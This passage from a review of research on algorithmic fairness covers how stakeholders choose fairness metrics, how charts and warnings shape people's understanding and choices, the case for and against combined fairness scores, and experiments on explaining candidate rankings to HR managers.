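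The other four participants thought a fair tool was one that used the right information to judge whether someone could repay. Luo and colleagues excluded them, as well as some answers from three others who didn't want the tool to use facts such as sex, because these views concern a tool's inputs and the study was about its results. This is a defensible way to keep an analysis coherent, but it means that leaving attributes out, one of the most popular principles in Burda and van Otterloo's hiring survey, could not have been the most popular in this study.

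For the most common combinations of fact and metric, participants accepted an average of 3% to 6% unfairness, which Luo and colleagues contrast with the 20% legal benchmark from the four-fifths rule. Participants' limits look stricter, but they mostly apply to differences, while the four-fifths rule limits a ratio. If a hiring tool selects 5% of men and 2% of women, the 3-point difference would meet even a 3% limit, but the impact ratio of 0.4 would fall below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

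### Negotiating a choice

An employer needs one policy, even if its staff and applicants prefer different metrics. After the individual sessions in *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues formed three teams of five or six people with different preferences and asked each team to agree unanimously on a metric.

The first team voted out metrics until it was split three to three between conditional demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Members of the second team explained their rankings to each other, but nobody changed their mind. The third team held a debate, and two people did most of the talking.

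All three teams ended up combining metrics. Two would apply conditional demographic parity first and then use counterfactual fairness to protect individuals. One of those two would also use consistency for this purpose. The third team put counterfactual fairness first.

These agreements may only postpone the conflict. Suppose a lender's tool rewards savings, and men tend to have more savings than women with the same type of job. If the tool ignores sex, it will approve men at a higher rate. The lender could equalise the rates by requiring less in savings from women, but then some rejected men would have been approved if they were women, which violates counterfactual fairness. The first team wanted to use counterfactual fairness to reconsider cases when someone complained. If enough of these men complained and won, the gap in approval rates would return.

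Participants learned about the metrics by discussing them. One understood what "nearest neighbours" meant in the consistency metric only when the team talked about it, and then argued against the metric because it would be hard to explain to others.

### Why the favourite keeps changing

| | Setting | Task | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | Loans | Rate three ways of dividing money | Shares in proportion to repayment rates |
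| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime, skin cancer | Pick the more discriminatory of two tools | Demographic parity |
| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Compare two models with stated rates | Equal rates of mistaken denial, against equal accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues, *EARN Fairness* | Credit rating | Rank eight metrics, then negotiate | Conditional demographic parity, then combinations |
| Luo and colleagues, *I think this is fair* | Credit rating | Choose a metric for each protected fact | Counterfactual fairness and self-made metrics |
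| Burda and van Otterloo | Hiring | Respond to 12 statements | Leaving out sensitive attributes; equal error rates |

Some of this variation is reasonable, since a person can consistently want one rule for bail and another for jobs. But demographic parity had far more support in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment than in Harrison and colleagues', although both teams asked American crowdworkers about criminal defendants.

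The findings differ partly because the studies offered different metrics. The top choice in the bail study was equal rates of mistaken denial, which roughly means that people who pose no risk are equally likely to be treated as risky whatever their race. Srivastava and colleagues left that metric out of their main experiment and included it only in a further run without demographic parity, so they never tested the two against each other. Conditional demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, which did well in the credit-rating studies, weren't options in either study of defendants.

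The studies also differed in what they told participants about the drawbacks of each choice. In Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment, participants did not have to give up any accuracy. Harrison and colleagues showed participants which inequality each model would leave in place. In *EARN Fairness*, the dashboard showed the tool's current score on each metric, but not how many more wrong decisions the tool would make if the lender enforced one. In *I think this is fair*, participants read about each metric's strengths and limitations, and heard before their final ranking that metrics might conflict. Ten of the 26 then changed their rankings, mostly by moving a single item.

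Learning about trade-offs can change people's minds. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier study in which support for letting a model consider race rose from 17% to 42% when people learned that this made it more accurate. None of the studies in the table randomly assigned some participants to learn all of a metric's drawbacks and others not to. A simple test could use the example of the 200 applicants. All participants would choose between the original tool and one that selects 52 men and 52 women, but a random half would first learn that at least 22 of those women would be unqualified and that accuracy would fall by at least 4.5 points. If support for equal selection rates were far lower in that half, much of the support in the other half would have come from not knowing these consequences.

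### Should stakeholders' answers decide?

The argument for letting stakeholders choose is that the choice is a value judgement, since no calculation can establish whether equal selection rates matter more than equal error rates. On this view, the people who work with a tool or live with its decisions hold the relevant values and express them in their answers, so a developer should build what they choose.

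Choosing between conflicting metrics depends on facts as well as values. One such fact is whether the records of who was qualified are biased. Bias in these records was the Dutch professionals' main complaint about equal opportunity. Stakeholders may know such facts better than a developer does, or they may have no way of knowing them.

Which values count depends on who takes part. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influence which facts people consider fair to use. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that such research implicitly assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Even a sincere, well-informed majority can be wrong. Saxena and colleagues' participants, for instance, judged the same division of money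 differently depending on the applicants' race. This could reflect a principled response to past injustice or prejudice, and the ratings alone can't show which.

The weakest step is assuming that the answers express people's values. If they do, a person's choice should stay the same when only the wording changes, respond to downsides the person cares about, and rest on a correct reading of the metric. The gap between "fair" and "unbiased" and the jump from 17% to 42% are discouraging evidence on the first two conditions.

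There is limited evidence on whether people read the metrics correctly. Verheyden and colleagues point out that researchers who built earlier tools for eliciting preferences, including the dashboard in *EARN Fairness* and the child welfare interface, assumed that people understood the metrics and never tested it. Harrison and colleagues did ask participants some questions about their graphs, which they describe as "imperfect and highly limited" questions, and a majority answered correctly. In *I think this is fair*, the researchers judged from participants' running commentary that everyone had understood. This method would catch obvious confusion but could miss mistakes that participants made confidently.

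Still, participants did not answer at random. Nobody in the second negotiating team gave up their ranking under pressure, and participants in the bail study could say which property had decided their choice. Studies using very different methods also found that people want a tool to compare applicants with others like them and to ignore irrelevant facts. Participants in the two credit-rating studies gave these reasons for their favourite metrics. Burda and van Otterloo's respondents wanted sensitive attributes left out, and staff and job seekers at the Danish recruitment agency mostly defined fairness as the same chance for people with the same qualifications.

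Participants' answers are therefore better evidence of what they care about than of which formula they would choose. An employer could reasonably use the answers to reject a tool that treats near-identical candidates differently. It would be much harder to justify using them to choose between equalized odds and calibration, because nobody has shown that participants would give the same answer if asked again a week later in different words.

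### Weighting opinions by understanding

Verheyden and colleagues propose giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the metrics. They are responding to frameworks such as WeBuildAI, in which stakeholders voted on how an algorithm should distribute donated food. They argue that these frameworks treat strong opinions as a possible sign of deeper engagement, when the person may only be confident and mistaken. In their study, participants' confidence poorly predicted their test scores. They therefore suggest giving people a brief test before combining a group's preferences, and teaching them what they misunderstood.

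The proposal is appealing because someone who thinks demographic parity means hiring the best people regardless of sex would not get the policy they thought they were voting for.

The objection is that scores rise with education, at least in Saha and colleagues' survey, so the weights could reduce the influence of some of the people whom hiring tools affect most. A pass mark could reduce it more than proportional weights would. Suppose half the voters are graduates who score 0.60 on average, and the other half did not finish high school and score 0.46 on average, the gap that Saha and colleagues estimated. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's score, graduates get 57% of the influence instead of 50%. If only people who score at least 0.60 may vote, and scores within each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20, graduates get about two-thirds.

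A short test also measures individuals unreliably, and it may test the wrong thing. Most of the marks in FairAware's test concern the dashboard's overall score, so weighting votes by that test would give more influence to people who know the software. A mistake in the answer key could be worse, because weighting votes by a test that repeated Verheyden and colleagues' error about the impact ratio would take influence away from the people who understood the ratio correctly.

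Teaching people before asking them would answer much of the objection if the teaching worked, because people with low scores would then get another explanation instead of a smaller vote. A brief demonstration helped people understand trade-offs in Yu and colleagues' bail study, but test scores hardly rose after people used FairAware. Group discussion may also help, as it did for the participant who had misjudged consistency, but a team dominated by two confident speakers could just as easily spread a misunderstanding.

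Researchers could also use the test to judge the explanation instead of the person. If half of the job seekers misread equal opportunity, the researchers would rewrite the description and ask again before counting anyone's preference. This takes longer, and some people may never pass. Those people could instead choose between concrete results, such as two lists of selected applicants, and leave the metrics to a specialist. Luo and colleagues warn that such indirect methods hide the metrics and may misrepresent what people want. Srivastava and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen, because their program could only match people to the metrics it had been given.

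If an organisation still wants to weight votes by test score, it could first fix each group's share of the total vote. Job seekers would keep half the vote whatever their scores, and the test would only shift influence among them. This would stop HR staff from gaining influence at job seekers' expense, but less educated job seekers could still lose influence to graduates. The organisation should also count the votes with and without the weights. If the same metric wins both times, it can drop the weights and avoid arguing about who deserves a say.

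## Showing group results and trade-offs in charts and interactive tools

Researchers can also use comprehension tests to compare displays. A chart explains figures better than a table does if its readers answer more questions correctly. Most of these comparisons have involved online crowdworkers, and most have been about criminal defendants, loans or investments. Replacing technical terms with everyday words helped people more than replacing a table with a chart. Displays also changed which tools people chose, even when there was no sign that they improved understanding.

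### Five ways to show the same tool

The most basic display is a table that counts right and wrong decisions for each group, like the one that introduced the 200 applicants. Computer scientists call it a confusion matrix. Readers can work out every group metric from it, but they have to do the division themselves. The tool selects 7 of the 70 unqualified women and 4 of the 40 unqualified men. Both rates are 10%, but the counts alone make the tool look more lenient towards women. Readers can also easily divide by the wrong total. The 7 women are 10% of the unqualified women but 23% of the selected women.

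With a bar chart of rates by group, readers don't have to calculate the rates themselves. One pair of bars would show that the tool selects 52% of men and 31% of women, and another that it selects 80% of the qualified people in each group. A vendor who printed only the second pair would hide the low impact ratio. Bars also make differences easier to see than ratios, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between differences and ratios can matter. If a stricter tool selected 5.2% of men and 3.1% of women, the impact ratio would still be 0.60, but the bars would look almost the same height on an axis running to 100%.

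A curve of accuracy against disparity shows many versions of a tool at once. Suppose the employer keeps the original selections and adds women drawn at random from those the tool rejected. Three points on the curve would be:

| Women selected | Gap in selection rates | Impact ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 points | 0.60 | 85.5% |
| 42 | 10 points | 0.81 | about 81% |
| 52 | 0 points | 1.00 | about 77% |

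The curve shows how many extra mistakes come with each step towards equal selection rates, which neither the table of decisions nor the bars can show. The curve alone does not show who loses out. Here the extra mistakes are unqualified women being selected, and no man loses his place. An employer with a fixed number of places would have to reject some men to select more women.

Sliders let people move between versions and watch the figures change, but users may not know what a slider controls. Moving a threshold changes whom the tool selects, whereas moving a weight on the FairAware dashboard changes only the overall score. Verheyden and colleagues found with their prototype that users may expect the metrics themselves to change with the weights.

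A single combined score is the quickest display to read and the one that hides most, since it doesn't show which metric is low.

### Plain labels helped more than new charts

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, first studied what makes a standard confusion matrix hard to understand. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 crowdworkers, using a table of predictions about reoffending with headings such as "true positive" and "false negative". In the survey, 98% had trouble with the terms, 54% couldn't tell in which direction to read the table, and 45% were confused by its layers. For example, some counted everyone labelled high-risk when the question was only about those who were labelled high-risk and reoffended.

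To address each problem, the researchers then replaced the technical terms with "labelled high risk" and "reoffended", and also drew a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart with these labels. In the main experiment, 483 crowdworkers who had never heard of a confusion matrix each saw one display and answered 11 questions. Four questions asked for a number in the display, four asked people to compare groups or work out a percentage, and three asked how the tool would treat a new defendant.

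| Display | Correct answers (of 11) | Correct answers about a new defendant (of 3) | "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.65 | 1.27 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 1.74 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram | 8.20 | 1.80 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart | 8.57 | 2.02 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart | 8.91 | 2.07 | 4.76 |

Participants answered about 1.5 more questions correctly with plain labels, and the flow chart added another 0.7. The bar chart improved only the answers about a new defendant. Shen and colleagues call the flow chart the most useful display, but it was not significantly better than the bar chart, so an employer has little reason to prefer either chart.

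Labels and charts also seem to help with different things. The labels mainly helped people find a number and did not significantly improve comparisons between groups. The flow chart improved both comparisons and predictions, which matter most for fairness. For example, one question asked in which group a person who won't reoffend is more likely to be labelled high-risk. Answering it requires comparing false positive rates, which is half of checking equalized odds. Even with the flow chart, people answered only about two of the three prediction questions correctly.

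Participants didn't find any of the charts significantly easier than the plain table. An employer who asked staff which display they found easiest would probably choose the table and lose the flow chart's benefit. The study didn't measure whether participants thought the tool was fair, so it can't show whether better understanding would have changed their opinion of it.

*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2019) compared a simplified chart of errors with standard tables and curves, using participants with three levels of expertise. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a later study that put Shen and colleagues' flow chart and bar chart side by side, and reports that adding totals was very helpful for comparing two tools. For the women in the hiring example, the totals would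 be 30 qualified and 70 unqualified, and 31 selected and 69 rejected. These would at least show readers the right number to divide by.

### Picking a point on the curve

In the bail study by Yu and colleagues, the people who used the table or text display also chose a version of the software. They moved a slider to set how readily the software predicted reoffending, and then picked a point on a curve of total errors against disparity between groups. Each point on the curve was a version for which no other version had both fewer errors and less disparity.

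Participants disagreed about which version was best. About 22% chose the one with the least disparity, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. They rated the display about 5.6 out of 7 for helping them find a version that matched their values. This is evidence that they liked the display, but not that it changed their choices, because the comparison group never chose a version.

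The curve also didn't show how many errors to expect from tossing a coin. In one example, reducing the disparity from 158 to 21 raised the number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If those counts cover all 3,000 defendants in the data, the most equal version was wrong in about 55% of cases, which is worse than chance. A line across the chart at 1,500 errors would have made this obvious.

Yu and colleagues measured disparity in numbers of people because numbers are easier to explain than rates. They reported the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the number of wrongful detentions and the other in the number of wrongful releases. Applied to the 200 applicants, this method gives a disparity of 6, because the tool rejects 12 qualified men and 6 qualified women. But this is a different measure of fairness from equalized odds, which the tool satisfies exactly, rejecting 20% of the qualified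 people in each group. A user who moved the control until the disparity reached zero would make the error rates unequal.

Using the display also affected trust in both directions. Among people who used it, 22% trusted the software more afterwards and 25% trusted it less, so an average trust rating would have shown almost no change. In the comparison group, which only answered questions, trust rose or fell for 30% in total. Some people who used the display gained trust because they could see how the software worked, while others lost it for much the same reason, including one who concluded that the settings could produce "almost any type of results desired by researchers".

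Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal justice experts, who understood both displays easily but were split over which they preferred. The researchers began recruiting at a conference on fairness in machine learning, so these experts were probably more comfortable with such displays than most judges or HR managers.

### Charts, warnings and the tool people choose

In Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues' *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), crowdworkers chose between two investment programs, either for themselves or for a client, with no real money at stake. One program gave men and women the same return, while the other earned more on average but favoured one sex. For example, the fair program might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants saw these figures as text or as bars.

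In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, participants chose the fair program 49.8% of the time when they read text and 34.8% when they saw bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, while a tall bar draws attention to the largest return. Participants' explanations for their choices fit this account. Those who worked out the gap tended to choose the fair program, and people who saw bars more often looked for the best return for their own sex.

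The display changed people's choices, and perhaps how much weight they gave to fairness, but this doesn't show that text helps people understand fairness better. Someone can see the gap clearly and still prefer the higher return. The researchers didn't test whether participants had understood the figures, and those who did better on a short reasoning test chose the fair program less often.

The advantage of text also disappeared in the second experiment, in which 410 people saw eight wordings or four styles of bar chart. They chose the fair program 42.7% of the time with bars and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues report this reversal as statistically significant, but they ran the test on percentages from repeated resamplings of the same participants, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are. It is safer to conclude that there was no difference. They also caution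 against comparing the two experiments, because the first used many levels of bias and the second used only two. That caution is fair, but it implies that the effect of text depends on the figures shown, so designers can't rely on it.

A written warning had a larger effect. In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some of which had the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the programs.

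| Warning | Fair program chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased program | 54.2% |
| On the fair program, wrongly | 25.4% |

The last row is worrying because the bars still showed equal returns for men and women. Many people seem to have followed the warning instead of checking it. Hiring dashboards use such signals too, and Verheyden and colleagues added traffic-light colours to FairAware after a pilot study. A dashboard that marked every impact ratio below 0.8 in red would flag both the original tool in the 200-applicant example and the tool that never makes a mistake, whose ratio is 0.50. If HR managers react to the colour as these participants reacted to the warning, some would reject the mistake-free tool without considering what the ratio leaves out.

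Text and charts can also affect which facts people think a tool should use. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (2021), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues analysed answers from 75 crowdworkers who saw data on defendants and borrowers, either summarised in words or plotted on a scatterplot. Participants could view the data by group, such as race or sex. They then decided whether a tool should use facts such as age, previous convictions or loan amount.

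Overall, people accepted more facts after reading text, but the effect depended on the kind of fact. In the lending scenario, the study's statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of accepting loan amount and more than halved the odds of accepting age.

Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that the result arose because scatterplots show differences between groups more clearly, but confusion could also explain it. People who saw scatterplots split by outcome, such as whether borrowers had repaid, were less confident in their decisions, and one found the graphs "incredibly difficult" to decipher. The researchers checked that participants could read ordinary graphs, but not that they had understood these. The two displays also differed in detail, since the text sorted the data into three bands while the scatterplot showed individual points. The study tested judgements of a tool's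 inputs, so it can't show whether a chart would change how fair people consider a tool's results.

### An animated map against plain figures

A more detailed display can reveal a problem that averages hide. The FairVizARD system (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how an algorithm matches taxis with passengers who share rides. Users watch taxis and requests move around a map of Manhattan and can look up waiting times or refused requests by neighbourhood. The researchers compared it with a dashboard of plain figures by having eighteen volunteers use both to judge which of two algorithms was fairer to passengers, drivers and the company.

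The researchers had identified four important differences between the algorithms. Participants noticed an average of 3.38 of them with FairVizARD's map and 3.22 with the figures. The gap amounts to about three more observations across all 18 people, so it isn't evidence that the map improved understanding. Participants found the figures easier to use and the map better for exploring, and they rated the two about equally easy to comprehend.

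The best argument for the map comes from a participant who noticed that one algorithm served Inwood and Harlem poorly and considered it less fair, knowing that more Black people live in those areas. The figures could not have shown this because the data didn't include race. The participant had already noted from the figures that the other algorithm served neighbourhoods more equally, so the map seems to have added a better reason for an existing view. A hiring dashboard could use local knowledge in a similar way by showing results for each department, since a recruiter may know why women rarely apply to one of them.

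Kumar and colleagues conclude that users need both displays, with the plain figures first. People who started with the figures finished the whole study nine minutes faster, probably because they knew what to look for in the map. The advice is sensible, but every participant had taken a course on algorithms and had some graduate education. People without that background might need more help with the map, or might not explore it at all.

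FairAware appears to be the only fairness display that researchers have tested with HR staff since 2025. All 70 participants used the same dashboard, so the study can't show whether they would have understood its figures better as a table, a flow chart or text. The evidence for choosing among these formats still comes from studies of crowdworkers reading about other subjects.

### The case for and against a combined score

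Showing every metric for every group quickly becomes unmanageable. On FairAware, showing four metrics for each gender and nationality in the data takes 60 figures, not counting age or combinations of attributes. Participants rated the mental demand of the tasks at 6.2 out of 7. A manager comparing five vendors' tools would have 300 figures to read. Supporters of combined scores argue that without a summary, such a manager will ignore most of the figures or pick a few arbitrarily.

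Some standards already summarize fairness in a single score. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) describes the TEC Standard, from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which combines several metrics into a "Bias Index" for each attribute, such as race or gender. The standard then combines these indexes into a Fairness Score, with values near 1 meaning little bias, so that people can assess a system "at a glance".

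In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that people who care about both accuracy and fairness have good reason to judge a tool by a weighted sum of the two. An employer has to choose one tool, and explicit weights at least let others see and challenge the employer's priorities.

The main objection is that two tools with opposite faults can get the same score. Suppose a score averages the impact ratio and the same ratio calculated only for qualified people (the share of qualified women selected divided by the share of qualified men selected).

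| | Original tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected, qualified / unqualified | 48 / 4 | 47 / 5 |
| Women selected, qualified / unqualified | 24 / 7 | 14 / 38 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ratio for qualified people | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Combined score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 64% |

Unlike the original tool, the second selects equal numbers of men and women, but it chooses among the women worse than chance, picking 47% of those who are qualified and 54% of those who aren't. With the original tool, an employer should ask whether its own records underrate women and why fewer qualified women apply, while with the second it should find out why the tool can't assess women. Someone who sees only the 0.80 figure for each tool can't tell which problem to investigate.

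Including accuracy in the score, as Kinney proposes, would distinguish these two tools, but the same problem would arise with other pairs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can rank a system higher even though it does worse on the measure that matters most. Suppose four measures have equal weights. A system that scores 100 on three and 0 on the fourth averages 75, and beats a system that scores 70 on all four. Fairness metrics can't always differ this much, since a tool that selects no women fails demographic parity as well as the impact ratio, but the two hiring tools show that the problem also occurs with less extreme figures.

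That paper's remedy is to check minimum standards first and use the score only to rank the systems that pass. If an employer required at least 0.8 on both ratios, neither hiring tool would pass, but the perfect tool would fail too. The employer therefore still has to decide which metrics should have a minimum, which requires the value judgement the score seemed to make unnecessary.

Kinney's argument is about how to rank tools once someone has chosen the weights. It doesn't imply that people should see only the total, least of all people who are still choosing the weights. FairAware also doesn't show that a total prevents overload. Its participants found the tasks demanding even with an overall score, and every version of the dashboard included that score, so there was no comparison without it.

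A tool could show a second number to warn readers when the first one hides a conflict between metrics. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index that rises when metrics give different values or rank groups differently. In the earlier FairAware example, group A did worse than group B on group balance but better on consistency, so the two metrics ranked them in opposite orders. An HR manager who saw a high index would know to look at the separate metrics, but the index would be another unfamiliar figure to explain.

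A simpler summary would give the lowest metric and its name. The original tool would get "0.60, impact ratio" and the second tool "0.60, selection of qualified people". This is almost as easy to read as a combined score, and the manager can see which metric to look into first. The summary would not show whether a tool has one low metric or several, so readers would need a way to see the other figures.

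## Explaining candidate rankings to HR managers

HR staff who use a hiring tool usually see a ranked list of people rather than fairness metrics. At the Danish agency Jobindex, recruiters see such a list before they search a database of more than 160,000 CVs, according to Kaya and Bogers. A vendor can add explanations of why one candidate ranks above another. In an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, explanations raised the managers' ratings of the list, but most of the explanations did not help them answer factual questions about it.

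### One list, three explanations

Suppose three people apply for a job as payroll manager. The plain dashboard shows only the first three columns of this table. The other two contain explanations that a vendor might add.

| Rank | Candidate | Skill match | Important features | What if? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 78% | Work experience, skill match | Second if she expected more than €51,500 |
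| 2 | Ben | 91% | Expected salary, skill match | First if he expected less than €49,500 |
| 3 | Clara | 85% | Work experience, expected salary | First with five more years of experience |

Without the explanations, the order looks wrong because Anna has the weakest skill match. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, describe a similar ranking in a vendor's advertisement, where the top candidate has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, with no reason given. Most of the advertised dashboards they looked at did not even state that the results came from AI.

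The invented tool calculates

score = skill match + 4 × years of experience − 2 × (expected salary in thousands of euros − 40) + 10 for a payroll certificate.

Anna has eight years of experience, expects €47,000 and has the certificate, so she scores 78 + 32 − 14 + 10 = 106. Ben has six years of experience and the certificate but expects €54,000, so he scores 97. Clara has three years of experience, expects €45,000 and has no certificate, so she scores 87.

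A feature-importance explanation lists the facts that moved a candidate's score most, here relative to the average of the three candidates. Anna's experience raises her score by 9 points and her skill match lowers it by 7. Ben's expected salary lowers his score by 11 points and his skill match raises it by 6. The explanation lists only the names of the features, as Kalff and Simbeck's version did, so "skill match" appears next to both candidates even though it counts against Anna and in favour of Ben. Charts made with SHAP or LIME, two common explanation methods, would add the size of each effect.

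A counterfactual explanation shows what would have had to be different for the result to change. It is more exact, but it describes only one way to change the result. For example, Clara would also come first with a certificate and three more years of experience, but the dashboard doesn't show this.

The third kind of explanation lists the model's general criteria, which are the same for every candidate. Here they would be long experience, a close skill match, a low expected salary and a payroll certificate. A manager who reads them learns what the tool rewards, but can't work out why Ben is second without also knowing his details and the weights.

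### What 410 HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt one of the advertised dashboards and made three further versions, each with one kind of explanation. Every participant judged the plain dashboard first and then one explained version, chosen at random. They rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each version was, and whether they could act on it. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about each version, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills".

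The third answer is a good idea, because an HR manager needs to know when a dashboard does not settle a question. It also fits the aims of the research project behind the study. In HTW Berlin's *Standards for Transparent AI (TranKI)*, the project's staff write that users cannot verify such systems in detail and do not need to, but should be able to put the results in context.

Kalff and Simbeck also measured AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and critically assess AI. Participants rated themselves on 15 statements such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". The researchers divided the scale into three equal parts, which put 91 people in the low group, 185 in the medium and 134 in the high.

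All three explanations raised the average rating of the dashboard, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for "what if" and from 2.85 to 3.11 for the general criteria. The next table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, first without an explanation and then with one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Guessing every answer would give an average of 1.67.

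| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only highly literate users who saw important features answered significantly more statements correctly. The least literate users did worse when they saw the "what if" column, and all users did worse when they saw the general criteria. An employer who relied on ratings would have missed the problem with the criteria, which raised ratings slightly more than the important features did.

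Kalff and Simbeck conclude that explanations have to suit the user's AI literacy. They suggest that counterfactuals are demanding because people have to reason about a hypothetical situation, and that the detailed criteria overwhelmed people. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure mental effort.

### How much of this holds up

The plain dashboard always came first, so fatigue or boredom with the same five statements could have lowered the second set of scores. The study had no group that saw the plain dashboard twice, which would have shown how large this effect was. Comparing the three explanations with each other is safer than comparing them with the plain dashboard, because all three came second.

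That comparison still favours important features when the highly literate users are excluded. If literacy was spread evenly across the three versions, the other participants' scores hardly changed with important features, but fell by about 0.4 with "what if" and 0.5 with the general criteria. Important features therefore look like the better choice, but it is unclear whether the other two explanations did any harm.

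The large gain among highly literate users is harder to interpret. It surprised Kalff and Simbeck, who note that this group started lower than any other. The group probably had about 45 members, and an unusually low first score tends to rise on a second attempt whatever happens in between. But the low start can't easily explain the whole gain. Highly literate users averaged about 2.25 on the plain dashboard across the three versions, and this group's second score of 3.35 is still 1.1 higher.

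Several of the smaller changes may be due to chance. With nine comparisons, a common correction requires a p-value below about 0.006 instead of 0.05. Only the large gain and the medium group's fall with the general criteria meet that threshold. The fall among low-literacy users shown counterfactuals (p = 0.031) does not, so it is a weak reason to withhold counterfactuals from inexperienced staff.

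Adding information can also change which answer is correct. For example, the right answer to "Clara would rank first with five more years of experience" is "you can't tell" on the plain dashboard, but "yes" with the "what if" column. Someone who chose "you can't tell" both times would lose a mark by ignoring the new column, which is different from finding it confusing. Other statements may have had two defensible answers. For Kalff and Simbeck's statement "The data foundation is known", both "no" and "you can't tell" seem reasonable if the dashboard doesn't mention its data.

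Answering habits might also explain why people who rated their AI literacy highly did worst on the plain dashboard, with each of the three groups. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence, which would fit the weak link between confidence and test scores in the FairAware study. But people who readily agree with "I can" statements may also readily answer "yes", and a sparse dashboard gives little reason to. Kalff and Simbeck's paper reports only total scores, but the open data, HTW Berlin's *Standards for transparent AI in Human Resource Management (TRANKI)* (2025), include all the questions in German and English, so other researchers could check the answers statement by statement.

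The claim that only people with at least medium literacy appreciated the explanations is also weakly supported. Ratings in the low-literacy group rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, not much less than the 0.3 to 0.4 in the high-literacy group, but with only about 30 low-literacy people per version, a rise that small would not be statistically significant. The group figures also don't match the overall figure for the general criteria. Even the smallest rises reported for the three groups would average about 0.37, while the reported overall rise is 0.26.

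One result holds despite these problems because it doesn't depend on the plain dashboard. Even with an explanation, eight of the nine groups averaged fewer than three correct answers out of five. HR managers misread a large part of what these dashboards showed, whichever explanation they had, so a vendor can't assume that adding an explanation makes a ranking clear.

### Real weights and shuffled weights

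Kalff and Simbeck's participants judged statements but didn't choose candidates. In *Creating Healthy Friction*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) studied ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives responsible for hiring, and gave them tasks closer to their real ones. Job seekers picked the best of five vacancies for an imaginary person, and the others picked the best of five candidates for a vacancy. All three groups could read the explanation as text, a bar chart or a graph linking the candidate to the job.

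Everyone did the task twice with the same five options. In one round, the explanation showed how much weight the program had given to each fact. In the other, the researchers had shuffled the weights, so a decisive fact could look trivial. The order of the rounds was random. If people use the weights, they should make better decisions with the real ones.

| Real / shuffled | Correctness (0 to 3) | Time in seconds | Trust (1 to 10) |
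|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 0.90 / 1.10 | 230 / 262 | 7.39 / 7.02 |
| Company representatives | 0.80 / 1.10 | 480 / 539 | 7.00 / 6.70 |
| Recruiters | 1.40 / 1.80 | 282 / 299 | 5.55 / 5.35 |

All three kinds of user were slightly faster and more trusting with the real weights, but also slightly less accurate. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The think-aloud recordings are more informative than the averages. Many participants took facts from the explanation, such as a candidate's past jobs, and weighed them by their own judgement. Company representatives and recruiters often chose a candidate with similar work experience and described that experience as the main factor in the program's ranking, even when the shuffled version gave it below-average weight. The text might differ only in saying "somewhat important" instead of "very important", and few people noticed.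 Recruiters and job seekers mostly relied on the text. Company representatives were more open to the graph, though they were split on it.

The weights were also easy to misread. They ran from 0 to 1 and showed how strongly a fact had influenced the program, but not in which direction, so a strong argument against a candidate looked like a strong argument in favour. The label "skill match" next to both Anna and Ben is ambiguous in the same way. Some participants wrongly assumed that all five options were the program's top recommendations, which made it more natural to read the weights as favourable. Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend listing each option's strengths and drawbacks separately.

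The study can't show that explanations are useless. Both versions contained the same facts, and nobody did the task without an explanation, so it tested only whether accurate weights help. Participants also saw the same options twice and only seven changed their choice, which made any difference hard to see. The statistical test treated each person's two results as if they came from different people, which made a real difference even harder to detect.

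The "correct" answers were also a doubtful standard. They came from records of how job seekers and employers had behaved on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, while the participants were Dutch speakers using their own sense of what makes a good match. An experienced recruiter could score badly on this task by applying sensible Dutch standards. If the five options were worth 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, random picks would average 1.2. Participants averaged 1.03 with the real weights and 1.33 with the shuffled ones.

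### Catching a wrong recommendation

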